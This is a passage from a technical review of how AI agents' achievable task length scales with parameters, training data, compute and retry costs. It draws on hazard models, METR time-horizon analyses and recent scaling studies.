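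The exponents of 0.36 and 0.34 for pixel models are close to Chinchilla's 0.34 for reducible loss, as one would expect if error fell in proportion to that loss. But this compares small image models with language models, and the pixel models' results on individual tasks imply exponents from 0.28 to 2.3. A better test would measure both loss and error per step in the same language models, at several sizes and with the same training data, which none of these four studies did.

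## Error rates that change during a task

The formula so far assumes that a model is as likely to fail at step 1,000 as at step 1. If the risk falls during a task, doubling the task's length may take only about 3.4 times as many parameters at α = 0.34, instead of 7.7. If the risk rises, doubling the length may take 11.5 times as many or more. Whether a changing risk changes the size exponent depends on how model size affects the risk.

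### From constant error to a changing hazard

The hazard is the chance of a first failure at the next step, given success so far. Adding up the hazards of all T steps gives the cumulative hazard, H(T). If each hazard is small, the chance of completing the task is

e^(−H(T)).

With a constant error, H(T) is simply εT. Suppose instead that

H(T) = ε·T^k,

where ε is the hazard at the first step. The hazard falls during the task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Setting the chance of success equal to q gives

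T^k = ln(1/q)/ε.

If ε follows the power law A·N^(−α), the required model size is

N = (A·T^k/ln(1/q))^(1/α) ∝ T^(k/α).

The next table applies this to a model with a 1% hazard at the first step, at α = 0.34.

| k | Hazard at step 100 | 50% horizon | Growth in N for a task twice as long | Growth in N for a task ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1% | about 1,170 steps | 3.4 times | 58 times |
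| 1 | 1% | 69 steps | 7.7 times | 870 times |
| 1.2 | 3% | 34 steps | 11.5 times | 3,400 times |

Statisticians often put the error inside the power instead, writing the chance of success as

exp(−(εT)^k).

This is a Weibull curve, a standard way to describe how long things last before they fail. For any one model, it can have exactly the same shape as the curve above. But solving it for length gives T = (ln(1/q))^(1/k)/ε, so halving ε always doubles the horizon. If ε again falls as N^(−α), then N ∝ T^(1/α), and doubling the task length takes 7.7 times as many parameters whatever k is.

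In the first formula, the hazard at each step falls as N^(−α). In the second, the reciprocal of the horizon falls as N^(−α), and the hazard at each step falls as N^(−kα). An exponent from tests of single steps, such as the 0.36 for pixel models, therefore belongs in the first formula, and one fitted to horizons, such as the 0.16 from permutation puzzles, belongs in the second.

The two formulas also differ in how much larger a model must be to become more reliable. Under the first, going from 50% to 99% reliability at a fixed task length takes about 260,000 times as many parameters, the same as with a constant error rate. Under the second, with k = 0.6, it takes about a billion times as many.

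The hazard need not follow a power of length. If ε multiplies some fixed pattern of risk, so that H(T) = ε·G(T), doubling the task length multiplies the required size by

(G(2T)/G(T))^(1/α).

For example, Guo and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o's error rate rises during permutation puzzles. With their estimate, going from 22 swaps to 44 multiplies the cumulative hazard by 2.7, so a model would need about 19 times as many parameters to stay as reliable at α = 0.34. For much longer puzzles, the factor for doubling the length would approach 59, because the cumulative hazard would grow roughly as the square of length.

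### Half-lives and falling hazards in METR's data

The main evidence for a constant hazard on realistic tasks is Ord's 2025 analysis, which gave each AI agent a half-life measured in human working time. Under a constant hazard, an agent that has completed an hour of work is exactly as likely to fail in the next minute as one that has just started. The chance of success depends only on the task's total time, so it is the same whether an hour-long task consists of six ten-minute parts or sixty one-minute parts.

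Ord compared exponential curves with METR's results on a chart and did not run a formal statistical test. People's success rate clearly fell more slowly on longer tasks than a constant hazard would predict. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would have completed 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the curve may combine people of different abilities.

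Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, propose the same exponential decline for models that reason in writing, with length measured as the smallest number of basic steps that solves a problem. This number is usually impossible to calculate, so they tested two predictions that follow from the proposal. The first is that accuracy should fall as they add steps to a problem, which would also happen if the hazard rose or fell during the task. The second is more specific to a constant hazard. A model that solves one problem 80% of the time and an unrelated one 70% of the time should solve both together 56% of the time. They report that most of the ten models they tested followed the first prediction reasonably well but not the second.

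Ord's revised view rests on a 2026 analysis that fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. Every AI model had a k below 1, typically around 0.6, while the value for people was about 0.37. Compared with a constant hazard, a k of 0.6 implies a higher success rate on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and a lower one on shorter tasks. The 99% horizon would be about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon, compared with 1/69 under a constant hazard.

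As models improved, k barely changed. Almost all the progress came from the other Weibull parameter, which scales the hazard by the same factor at all times. This supports treating k as fixed, at least as a first approximation. It does not show which formula for model size is right, because scaling the hazard at every step also stretches the curve over longer tasks. Choosing between the formulas would require comparing these fits with the models' parameter counts.

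Ududec (2025), in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reached a similar formula by a different route. Suppose a task has n necessary steps, and π_i is the chance of doing step i well enough, given success on the earlier ones. The chance of completing the task is then

π₁·π₂·…·π_n = exp(−Σ(−ln π_i)).

The sum is the cumulative "surprisal", which plays the role of H(T). This equation holds for any pattern of errors. Ududec then assumed that the sum grows roughly as a power of task length, and fitted

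ln H = (model effect) + k·ln T + (task effect).

A model effect raises or lowers each model's hazard on all tasks, and a task effect allows some tasks to be harder than others of the same length.

Groups of models did better or worse on the same tasks than METR's curve predicted. Ududec's formula removed this pattern, but a similar one remained among groups of tasks. The talk gave no value for k, so it does not show whether the hazard rises or falls. It does suggest that differences between tasks matter, and these can make a constant hazard appear to fall.

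### How easy and hard tasks can imitate a falling hazard

Suppose half of all tasks have a 0.1% chance of failure per step, the other half have a 5% chance, and neither rate changes. At the first step, the average hazard is 2.55%. By step 100, almost every run on a hard task has failed, so the surviving runs are nearly all on easy tasks and the average hazard is 0.13%. The apparent hazard has fallen about 20-fold, although no agent has become more reliable during a task.

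Ord warned of this possibility in a footnote to the original half-life paper. It also affects the formula for model size. Let z be the difficulty of a task relative to others, so that its constant hazard is zε. The average chance of success on tasks of length T is then

the average of e^(−zεT) over all values of z.

Because length and error appear only as the product εT, a larger model that halves the hazard on every task doubles the horizon at every level of reliability, and N ∝ T^(1/α) still holds. With a suitable mix of tasks, the average success rate is exactly exp(−(εT)^k) with k below 1. So if the k of 0.6 comes entirely from mixing easy and hard tasks, doubling the length takes 7.7 times as many parameters rather than 3.4. This assumes that larger models improve equally on easy and hard tasks and that longer tasks have the same mix.

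Longer tasks may also contain harder steps. The forum post *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* explains METR's curves this way, without any hazard. In its model, a task's difficulty is the difficulty of its hardest part, and a longer task has more chances to contain a very hard one. The task draws n_T random numbers and the AI model draws n_M. The AI succeeds if it has the largest number, which happens with probability

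n_M/(n_M + n_T).

If n_T is proportional to task length, this gives the S-shaped curve that METR uses, with a slope of 1 on the appropriate scale. The fitted slopes for 14 AI models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, which the post describes as reasonably close to 1. If n_M grows as N^α, the required size again grows as T^(1/α), even though errors don't accumulate from step to step. Ord replied that it would be more natural for an agent to face the subtasks one by one, with a different chance of success at each. The post acknowledges that an agent can also fail at a subtask easier than the hardest one.

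Human time may not measure difficulty evenly. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 METR tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI barely rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take 30, but rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. If so, the factor by which N must grow to double the human time depends on the starting point, even if doubling the number of equally hard steps always takes the same factor.

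### What repeated runs reveal

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that a Weibull curve with a fitted k of 0.6 is compatible with any k of 0.6 or more within individual tasks, so the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising. In a simulation with a constant hazard and tasks of mixed difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53.

Repeated runs of the same task provide the missing information. If two runs are independent, their combined cumulative hazard is twice that of one run, so the chance that both succeed equals the chance that a single run succeeds on an equally difficult task 2^(1/k) times as long. Plotted against task length, the curve for two successes therefore has the same shape as the curve for one, with every length divided by 2^(1/k).

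For example, suppose an agent's 50% horizon is 60 minutes. If the hazard within tasks is constant, two runs will both succeed half the time on 30-minute tasks. That task length is 42 minutes if k is 2 and 19 minutes if k is 0.6.

The paper applied this test to two public releases of METR's data and found no good evidence that the hazard falls within tasks. In the earlier release, the results for the five most capable models all pointed to a rising hazard, even when the analysis compared only runs from different batches. This restriction matters because runs launched together may fail for a shared reason, such as a fault in the test server, which would make the hazard seem to rise.

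The later release gave weaker support. Only five of its ten most capable models had enough runs in different batches, and three of these showed a rising hazard. Across all 20 models the paper analysed in this release, the median estimate of k was about 1.5. When the analysis included only tasks that METR had timed people doing, the median was about 1.3, and the results for all ten of the most capable models were consistent with a constant hazard.

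If size lowers the hazard at each point in a task as N^(−0.34), doubling the task length would take about 21 times as many parameters at k = 1.5, and 14 times at k = 1.3. A k above 1 could mean that agents become less reliable as they work, or that tasks that take people twice as long are more than twice as hard for AI from the start. METR's data cannot separate these explanations because no task appears at several lengths. Telling them apart would require running agents on, say, the first quarter, the first half and the whole of the same task.

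### Do mistakes lead to more mistakes?

Accuracy fell from turn to turn in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, even though mixed difficulty is not a problem there. To find out why, they replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

When all the earlier answers were correct, any decline in accuracy must have come from the longer context rather than from past mistakes. Larger models declined less than smaller ones, and three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100. Errors in the history lowered accuracy further, and more errors lowered it more. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Even the largest models showed it when they answered without first reasoning in writing.

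Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from language models learning to continue text plausibly. A larger model is better at recognising a pattern in its context, including a pattern of wrong answers. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. The effect may be absent because reinforcement learning trained these models to get the answer right rather than continue the pattern, or because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the context.

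These two causes of decline affect the required model size differently. When one mistake fails a task, self-conditioning cannot affect the horizon, because it can only add mistakes to a run that has already failed. The hazard covers only runs that have not yet failed. Sinha and colleagues included failed runs when they measured accuracy at later turns, so the decline they found overstates the rise in the hazard.

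The decline in accuracy that occurs even with a correct history shortens the horizon, and this decline is smaller in larger models. A larger model may therefore have a lower hazard at the first step and a slower rise afterwards. Suppose a model starts with a 1% hazard and k = 1.2, which gives a 50% horizon of 34 steps. If a larger model halves the initial hazard, the horizon grows to 61 steps with the same k, or to 88 if k also falls to 1.1. If k does fall with model size, formulas that keep it fixed overstate how large a model must be for longer tasks.

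On tasks that allow recovery, self-conditioning can prevent a model from repairing its first mistake. If the share of mistakes that go unrepaired rises with model size, longer tasks need larger models than the formula gives. Suppose α is 0.34 and a tenfold increase in size raises the unrepaired share from 50% to 60%. The rate of unrepaired mistakes then falls with an exponent of 0.26, and doubling the task length takes 14 times as many parameters. Sinha and colleagues found that, among models without reasoning, self-conditioning was stronger in larger ones, but they did not measure how often these models repaired their mistakes.

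They also looked for the effect in failed runs on more realistic benchmarks. They estimate that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks. They identified these cases by reading descriptions of what went wrong. Unlike the experiment with artificial histories, this method cannot show that the first mistake caused the later ones, because a task that is too hard for an agent could cause them all.

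### Accuracy in longer runs and documents

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* reports that accuracy fell within runs, although a curve that assumes a constant error rate fitted most of its results. Pooled over long runs, step accuracy averaged 58% in the first third and 44% in the last. The first error typically came about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it. The average for the last third therefore includes many runs that had already gone wrong, so it could be lower even if the chance of a first error were the same at every step.

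One of the study's tasks gives better evidence of a rising hazard. An agent had to follow a hidden chain of links by using a tool to reveal each one. Qwen2.5-72B completed every chain of two or four links and 87% of chains of eight. A constant hazard would give about 76% on chains of 16, but the model completed only 13%. Judging by the success rates, there were probably about 15 runs at each length, so the rates are imprecise, but this drop is too large to be due to chance alone. Some of the smaller models did better on 16 links than on eight, which no hazard can explain if the chains differ only in length.

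Reliability per step rose with model size among the study's six open models, which had 1.2 billion to 671 billion parameters. The correlation with the logarithm of size was 0.36, so size accounted for only about 13% of the variation. This correlation doesn't give a value for α, because the models came from different developers and it measures how closely reliability follows size, not how fast error falls as size increases.

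The study's projections for longer tasks are harder to interpret. They start from an average reliability of 61% per step and give 42% success on eight-step tasks, but 0.61^8 is only about 2%. Averaging separate projections for many models and tasks could produce the higher figure, since the most reliable combinations would account for most of the successes. In that case, the projections describe a mixture of models and tasks rather than a single agent with 61% reliability.

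The study also tested whether the length of the context or the number of steps caused the decline. Shortening the context while keeping the same number of steps made success fall faster as tasks got longer. But Sinha and colleagues found that keeping only recent turns helped on the running-sum task. A longer context can contain both harmful mistakes and information the model needs. In the running-sum task, the model needs only the current total from earlier turns, but in other tasks, removing earlier text may remove useful work.

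In *Staying on Task*, Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026) tested much longer outputs. Models had to transform every record in a document, for example by solving sums, sorting lists of identifiers or rearranging a table. The input and output together ranged from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, with 240 documents at each length. The researchers turned off reasoning or set it as low as possible.

Qwen3.5-122B got 88% of records right in the shortest documents and 44% in the longest. In the longest, it was only three percentage points ahead of Qwen3.5-35B, which has less than a third as many parameters.

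But the difference was greater for whole documents. The larger model completed 11 of the 240 longest documents without an error (4.6%), and the smaller one completed two (0.8%). If −ln of the success rate falls as N^(−α), these figures imply an α of about 0.35, close to the Chinchilla exponent. This agreement is weak evidence, because one more or one fewer success by the smaller model would change α considerably. The documents also varied greatly in difficulty. At the longest length, the larger model got 95% of arithmetic records right but only 17% of table entries.

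The fall in record accuracy also does not measure how the hazard changes during a run. In a longer document, the model has more input to search even for the first record, and some table tasks used larger dictionaries in longer documents. In documents without record numbers, the scoring matched answers by position, so leaving out one record could make all later records count as wrong. Willette and colleagues found that models often sorted a list correctly but had copied the wrong identifiers, which suggests they had lost their place rather than forgotten the task.

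Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) argue in *Beyond pass@1* that success falls faster than a constant hazard predicts. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, with three attempts at each task under each of two agent designs. With the simpler design, average success was 76% on tasks that take people up to five minutes, 60% on tasks of five to 30 minutes, 51% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, and 52% on longer tasks.

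Their conclusion depends on how much longer the longer tasks are. Qwen3-30B completed 76% of the shortest tasks and 22% of those lasting 30 minutes to two hours. Khanal and colleagues treated the second group as four times as long, in which case a constant hazard would give 33% success. In human time, however, even a 30-minute task is six times as long as a five-minute one, and a constant hazard per minute would give 19%. If the typical ratio were 20, it would give 0.4%, far below the measured 22%. The results in human time therefore fit a falling hazard, or a mix of easy and hard tasks, better than a rising hazard.

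Measuring task length in steps might give a different answer, because the number of steps does not grow in proportion to human time. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. On a score that gives partial credit, results for software fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. Results for document processing barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71.

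Khanal and colleagues also found that a larger share of runs failed before completing the first subtask when the task was longer. For GLM-4.5 Air, this share rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. They take this as a sign that one error leads to another, but it is better evidence that long tasks are harder from the start, because the agent had not yet completed any work that could have made later steps riskier.

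### Where failures begin

Records of failed runs can show when an error first occurred, even if its effects became visible only later. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs by systems of cooperating agents. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the failure typically became visible much later. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but the agents usually did not act on it, and when they did, their response never removed the error.

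A constant hazard could also produce early faults, so they don't establish that the hazard falls during a task. If the hazard were constant and tasks were so hard that a run had about a 2% chance of avoiding any fault, the median first fault in failed runs would also come about 18% of the way through. Mistakes can also make runs longer, which moves the original fault closer to the beginning as a share of the whole. In one example from Wang and colleagues, an agent messaged the wrong person and then spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Estimating the hazard would also require successful runs, which the study did not include.

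The hazard late in a task is hard to measure because few runs get that far without failing. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the number of usable runs shrinks geometrically as a task goes on. With a constant hazard of 1%, only about 49 of 1,000 runs would reach step 300 without a failure. Over the next ten steps, about five of these would fail if the hazard were still 1%, and about nine if it had doubled, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Smaller models fail sooner and leave even fewer runs to measure, which makes it especially hard to tell whether k changes with model size.

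## Data, training compute and running cost of a larger model

Without more training data, adding parameters lengthens the tasks a model can complete only up to a limit. With the Chinchilla exponents, doubling the task length takes 7.7 times the parameters and 11.9 times the data, and so about 91 times the training compute. The larger model also costs more to run, so for tasks below a certain length, a smaller model can be cheaper even if it often fails and has to start again.

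### Parameters and data together

The Chinchilla formula splits reducible loss into a parameter term, A/N^α, and a data term, B/D^β, where D is the number of training tokens. If task failures make up a fixed share of the reducible loss, the horizon is proportional to

1/(A/N^α + B/D^β).

Chinchilla's parameter term is 0.083 nats and its data term is 0.163 nats. With the same data, ten times as many parameters would lengthen the horizon by 23%, and infinitely many would lengthen it by only 51%.

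Doubling the horizon means halving the sum of the two terms. If a model already has the compute-optimal mix of parameters and data, halving each term requires the least training compute. This takes 2^(1/0.34) = 7.7 times the parameters and 2^(1/0.28) = 11.9 times the data. Training compute is roughly 6ND operations, so it grows about 91-fold. A task ten times as long would need 870 times the parameters, 3,700 times the data and 3.3 million times the compute.

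With Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected exponents, doubling the horizon takes only 6.6 times the data and 49 times the compute.

A developer can also trade one resource for the other. The next table shows several ways to double Chinchilla's horizon under the original formula.

| Growth in training data | Growth in parameters | Growth in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2.7 times | No size is enough | – |
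| 5 times | 74 times | 370 times |
| 11.9 times | 7.7 times | 91 times |
| 50 times | 1.8 times | 89 times |
| 154 times | None | 154 times |

In the last row, the model stays at 70 billion parameters. Training it would take about 215 trillion tokens, far more than the 500 billion that Hoffmann and colleagues used in their largest fitted runs, so the formula may not hold there. But a smaller model needs less compute to run. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and generating text takes about two. By that estimate, the 70-billion-parameter model would need less total compute than one 7.7 times larger once users had generated about 39 trillion tokens. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers who want cheap models already use up to 2,000 training tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20.

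Majumdar derives a stricter formula, in which the scarcer resource alone sets the reducible loss:

L = E + max(A/N^α, B/D^β).

In this theory, the amount of training data limits how many patterns a model can learn, and the number of parameters limits how many it can represent. The lower limit determines the loss. With the Chinchilla constants, data would set the lower limit, so adding parameters would not lengthen Chinchilla's horizon at all without more data.

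Majumdar presents the additive formula as the special case in which the two terms are equal, but the formulas then differ by a factor of two, because the sum of two equal terms is twice their maximum. If the terms start equal, doubling the horizon requires the same increase in resources under both formulas, because halving both terms halves the loss in either one.

### When new text runs out

Kim and colleagues estimate that the supply of web text grows by 3% a year, while the compute developers use for pretraining grows fourfold. To see what happens when compute is plentiful but text is scarce, they trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. With standard methods, a tenfold increase in parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1 nats, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The larger model had overfitted, meaning it had learned details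 of the training text that did not carry over to new text. The additive formula cannot describe this result, because in it more parameters always lower the loss.

Overfitting stopped when the researchers used a much stronger penalty on large weights, up to 30 times the usual strength. The loss then fell smoothly as

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

with N in billions. An exponent of 1.02 seems to mean that doubling the parameters doubles the horizon. But the floor of 3.43 includes all the loss that only more data could remove. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, the part that a larger model could remove is just 0.04 nats. If the rest contains errors that make tasks fail, those errors limit the horizon however large the model becomes.

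Kim and colleagues found better uses for the extra compute than training a single larger model. They trained several 300-million-parameter models separately and averaged their predictions. Three of these models together had a lower loss than the fit predicted for a single model of any size. The researchers then trained one 300-million-parameter model to imitate eight of them, and it kept 83% of the improvement while taking an eighth as much compute to run as the eight together.

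Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested the additive formula on models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained repeatedly on 100 million to 400 million distinct tokens. As in the Farseer runs, larger models gained more from extra data, which the additive formula does not allow for. Xu and colleagues propose

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ),

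where U is the number of distinct tokens and ρ sets how strongly the scarcer resource dominates. As ρ grows, the formula approaches Majumdar's. They fitted it to the three smaller datasets and predicted the losses on the largest with a typical error of 0.006 nats, compared with 0.031 for the additive formula.

The fitted data exponent of 0.125 implies an α of about 0.14. Halving the reducible loss would then take roughly 130 times the parameters and 260 times the distinct data. Those factors are probably too high. The fitted loss floor of 0.31 nats is implausibly low for web text, and a floor that is too low makes the fitted exponents too small.

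### Training on longer tasks

In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token, however long the text. In reinforcement learning on a long task, the reward may come only at the end, so it is harder to tell which actions led to it. Longer tasks may therefore require more training even for a model of the same size.

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, isolated this effect by training a model to label handwritten digits, with a point for each correct answer. The digits were independent, so each point depended only on the latest answer, but the researchers set the training algorithm to spread the credit over roughly the last h answers. A larger h makes the feedback noisier, as a delayed reward would, without making the digits harder to label.

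Their analysis shows that the variance of each training update is approximately a constant plus a multiple of h. Averaging over twice as many examples halves the variance, so the number of examples needed to reach a given accuracy should be

a + b·h,

where a and b depend on the model and the target accuracy. They varied h from 1 to 256 and counted the examples needed for 99% accuracy. The counts followed this formula closely, though less so for short horizons and large models.

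Once the horizon h is large, doubling it doubles the compute needed to train a model of a given size. In theory, this does not change the exponent relating the best model size to compute. The measured exponent fell somewhat at longer horizons, but Hilton and colleagues could not separate this drop from the effect of stopping the larger models' training too early.

If the same rule holds for language-model agents, a task twice as long needs twice as much reinforcement learning, in addition to whatever a lower error per step requires. Even if this doubled all the training compute, the total would rise from 91 times to about 180 times. But real tasks can require a model to discover a long sequence of actions before it receives any reward. The experiment leaves out this major difficulty because each digit is independent of the previous answers.

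An earlier proposal, the horizon length hypothesis, used the length of a task's feedback loops to predict how much compute a model needs to learn it. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a review by the AI research group Epoch, gives the example of running a company, whose feedback loops may be 100 million times as long as those for balancing a pole. Multiplying the training compute by that factor would probably far overestimate the compute needed, because a model can learn most of what it needs on shorter tasks. Language models already learn this way, first pretraining on single tokens and then training on whole answers. Epoch found modest theoretical support for the hypothesis and inconclusive experimental evidence, and concluded that horizon lengths were too hard to measure for the hypothesis to be useful in forecasting.

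*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) estimates on theoretical grounds that the training data a language-model agent needs grows as the 1.25th power of its longest run, so doubling the length takes 2.4 times the data. Compute can grow faster, because relating each token to all earlier ones takes work that grows with the square of the length. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) reduces that work by training a model on short stretches of reasoning that each start from a summary of the work so far.

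Training on long runs can also slow learning or teach bad habits. In *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), web agents with a fixed limit of 20 actions learned slowly because of noisy credit assignment, although the long limit helped on sites that required exploration. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) found that agents trained on longer examples sometimes kept trying to correct a working program until they broke it. On one task, the agent trained at the study's 8K length setting succeeded in five of eight attempts, and the 16K agent succeeded in three. That difference could be due to chance, but the 16K agent also took 23 rounds per run, compared with 13 for the 8K agent.

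*RoboJEPA* (2026) compared robot models trained to predict ten steps ahead with models trained to predict two. With enough compute, the ten-step models had a lower loss floor. They also used higher-resolution images, so the extra steps may not explain all of the improvement.

### The cheapest model for a task

If an agent can retry a failed task, the most economical model may be one that usually fails. Suppose that each attempt runs to the end, that checking the result is free, and that a failed attempt restarts from scratch. Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, calculate the resources used per completed task as

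r·T/p^T,

where r is the amount used per step and p is the accuracy per step. The failed attempts are included in this cost. If r is proportional to N and the error ε is small, the cost per success is proportional to

N·T·e^(εT).

A larger model raises the first factor and lowers the last. To find the cheapest size, substitute ε = A·N^(−α) and take logarithms:

ln(cost) = ln N + ln T + A·T·N^(−α) + constant.

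The cost is lowest where the derivative with respect to ln N is zero:

1 − α·A·T·N^(−α) = 0, or εT = 1/α.

At α = 0.34, the model with the lowest cost per completed task has an εT of 2.9, so its chance of success is e^(−2.9), or about 5%, and it needs 19 attempts on average. In the running example, where a model with 1 billion parameters has an error of 1% per step, the lowest-cost model for a 100-step task has about 42 million parameters. A model that succeeds half the time has 2.9 billion parameters and costs about seven times as much per completed task.

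Retries allow a smaller model, but its required size N grows just as fast with task length T. Because εT stays at 1/α, a task twice as long requires half the error per step, so N grows as T^(1/α). Each attempt also has twice as many steps, so doubling the task length multiplies the running cost per success by about 15.

The 5% figure depends on how the agent handles failure. If checking an attempt costs as much as running it, the cheapest model succeeds 23% of the time. If the software detects the first error immediately and stops the attempt, failures cost less, and the cheapest model succeeds about 2% of the time. Restarting from a saved checkpoint would reduce the wasted work further. All these cases require waiting for repeated attempts or paying to run many at once.

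Parameter count is only a rough measure of running cost, because some models, called mixtures of experts, use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, Hilton and colleagues suggest measuring size by the number of operations the model performs each time it runs.

### Break-even lengths

Siraj and Barbati also derive the length at which two models cost the same per success. If model b is more accurate than model a but uses more resources per step, this length is

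T* = ln(r_b/r_a)/ln(p_b/p_a).

The smaller model costs less per success on short tasks, and the larger model costs less on long ones. Suppose the smaller model has an accuracy of 99% per step, and the larger one has an accuracy of 99.5% but costs 7.7 times as much to run. They break even at about 405 steps. On a 100-step task, the smaller model costs less than a quarter as much per success. At 405 steps, it succeeds only 1.7% of the time and the larger model 13%, which offsets the larger model's higher running cost. If each attempt stops at its first error, the break-even length rises to about 530 steps.

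Energy, money and time each have their own break-even length, because two models rarely differ by the same factor in all three. For tasks between the shortest and longest of these lengths, the choice of model depends on which resource matters most to the user.

In a pilot study, Siraj and Barbati measured the energy use of 15 open models with 0.6 billion to 27 billion parameters on two tasks. In the first, the model had to keep a running total of a customer's order. In the second, it had to choose the right tool call for each of a series of changes to a customer's account. Each model attempted 15 runs of 150 steps on each task.

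| Comparison in the order task | Energy per success, smaller model | Energy per success, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps: Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3.8 27B | 0.39 kJ | 4.2 kJ |
| 100 steps: Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 8B | 39 kJ | 10.4 kJ |

Llama 3.2 3B used the least energy on order tasks of three to about 100 steps, and Qwen3 8B used the least on longer ones. On the harder tools task, the 27-billion-parameter model became the most efficient at about 50 to 60 steps.

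The formula's break-even length fell within the 95% interval of the observed one in 72 of 88 cases, but the researchers estimated the error rates from the same runs, which makes the test less demanding. The assumption of a single break-even length held in 129 of 188 comparisons between models. The models crossed more than once in 48 comparisons and never crossed in 11. Many of the cases with repeated crossings involved two models that used nearly the same energy, or had extra crossings in the first few steps.

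Larger models were worthwhile at these fairly short lengths partly because their errors fell faster than N^(−0.34). From Qwen3's 0.6-billion-parameter model to its 14-billion-parameter model, the error per step fell from 8.2% to 0.2% on the order task and from 16.5% to 3.1% on the tools task. These drops imply exponents of about 1.2 and 0.5, although the first is based on only a few errors by the larger model. With those exponents, the cheapest model would succeed about 43% of the time on the order task and 15% on the tools task, compared with 5% for an exponent of 0.34.

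Cost per success matters less when an agent cannot undo its actions. Siraj and Barbati calculate that only the 27-billion-parameter model could handle order tasks of about 112 to 230 steps with at least a 90% chance of success on the first attempt. When the agent could retry freely, that model was not the most energy-efficient at any length they tested on that task. On the tools task, no model met the 90% standard beyond about nine steps.

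### When retries cost more than expected

The formula for cost per success assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Real tasks differ in difficulty, and the tasks that remain after a failed attempt are mostly the hard ones.

Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, gives an example in which half of the tasks have a 90% chance of success and half have a 10% chance. One attempt at each task completes half of them, which is two attempts per success. Retrying each failed task once raises the share completed to 59%, but it also raises the average to about 2.5 attempts per success, because 90% of the retried tasks have the 10% chance. Huang proves that if attempts are independent and equally expensive, retries raise the cost per success unless every task has the same chance of success, in which case the cost stays constant.

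Using recorded runs of a coding agent on 500 software tasks, Huang estimated that allowing four attempts instead of one would raise the share completed from 59.7% to 70.0%. The average cost per completed task would rise from $0.70 to $1.32. Each additional task completed on the second attempt cost about $3, and each one completed on the fourth cost about $10.

The cheapest model is larger when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of all tasks have half the average error rate and the other half have 1.5 times the average. If the user retries until every task succeeds, the cheapest model at α = 0.34 is about 2.6 times as large as it would be if all tasks were equally hard. It succeeds on about 19% of first attempts, compared with 5% for the cheapest model when all tasks are equally hard.

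A weaker model may also take more steps. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), GPT-5-nano had the lowest price per token but averaged 78 calls and 144 minutes per task, compared with 56 calls and 47 minutes for DeepSeek-V3.2. Failed runs cost 27% more than successful ones. Comparing models by price per step would therefore make the weaker model look cheaper than it is.

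Which model offers the best value also depends on how consistent the agent must be. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compared 18 models on 507 business tasks, with 20 trials of each task. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per successful attempt, at $0.127, and GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth. Ranked by cost per task completed in all 20 trials, Astra rose to second and Sol fell to third.

### Richer and poorer developers

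If larger models cost so much more to train, the developers with the most money might keep a permanent lead. Fogelson and colleagues argue that this depends on how performance is measured. In their example, a rich developer triples its spending on training compute every year, while a poorer one keeps its spending constant. Both benefit from better hardware, which gives 1.36 times as much compute per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which make that compute 2.8 times as effective. The rich developer's effective compute grows about 11-fold a year and the poorer one's about fourfold.

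They prove that the gap between the two developers must eventually close on any measure with an upper limit, such as accuracy on a fixed set of tasks, because both approach the same limit and the rich one only gets there first. On a measure without a limit, if performance grows smoothly enough, the gap closes only when performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. A horizon that grows as a power of compute grows much faster than that, so the rich developer keeps its lead.

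Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with METR's older trend, in which the time horizon doubles every seven months, and start both developers at GPT-4's level. By their formula, after three years the rich developer's horizon is five times as long as the poorer developer's, and its model completes 75% of one-hour tasks, compared with 42%. After ten years, the rich developer's horizon is about 210 times as long, but both models complete over 97% of one-hour tasks.

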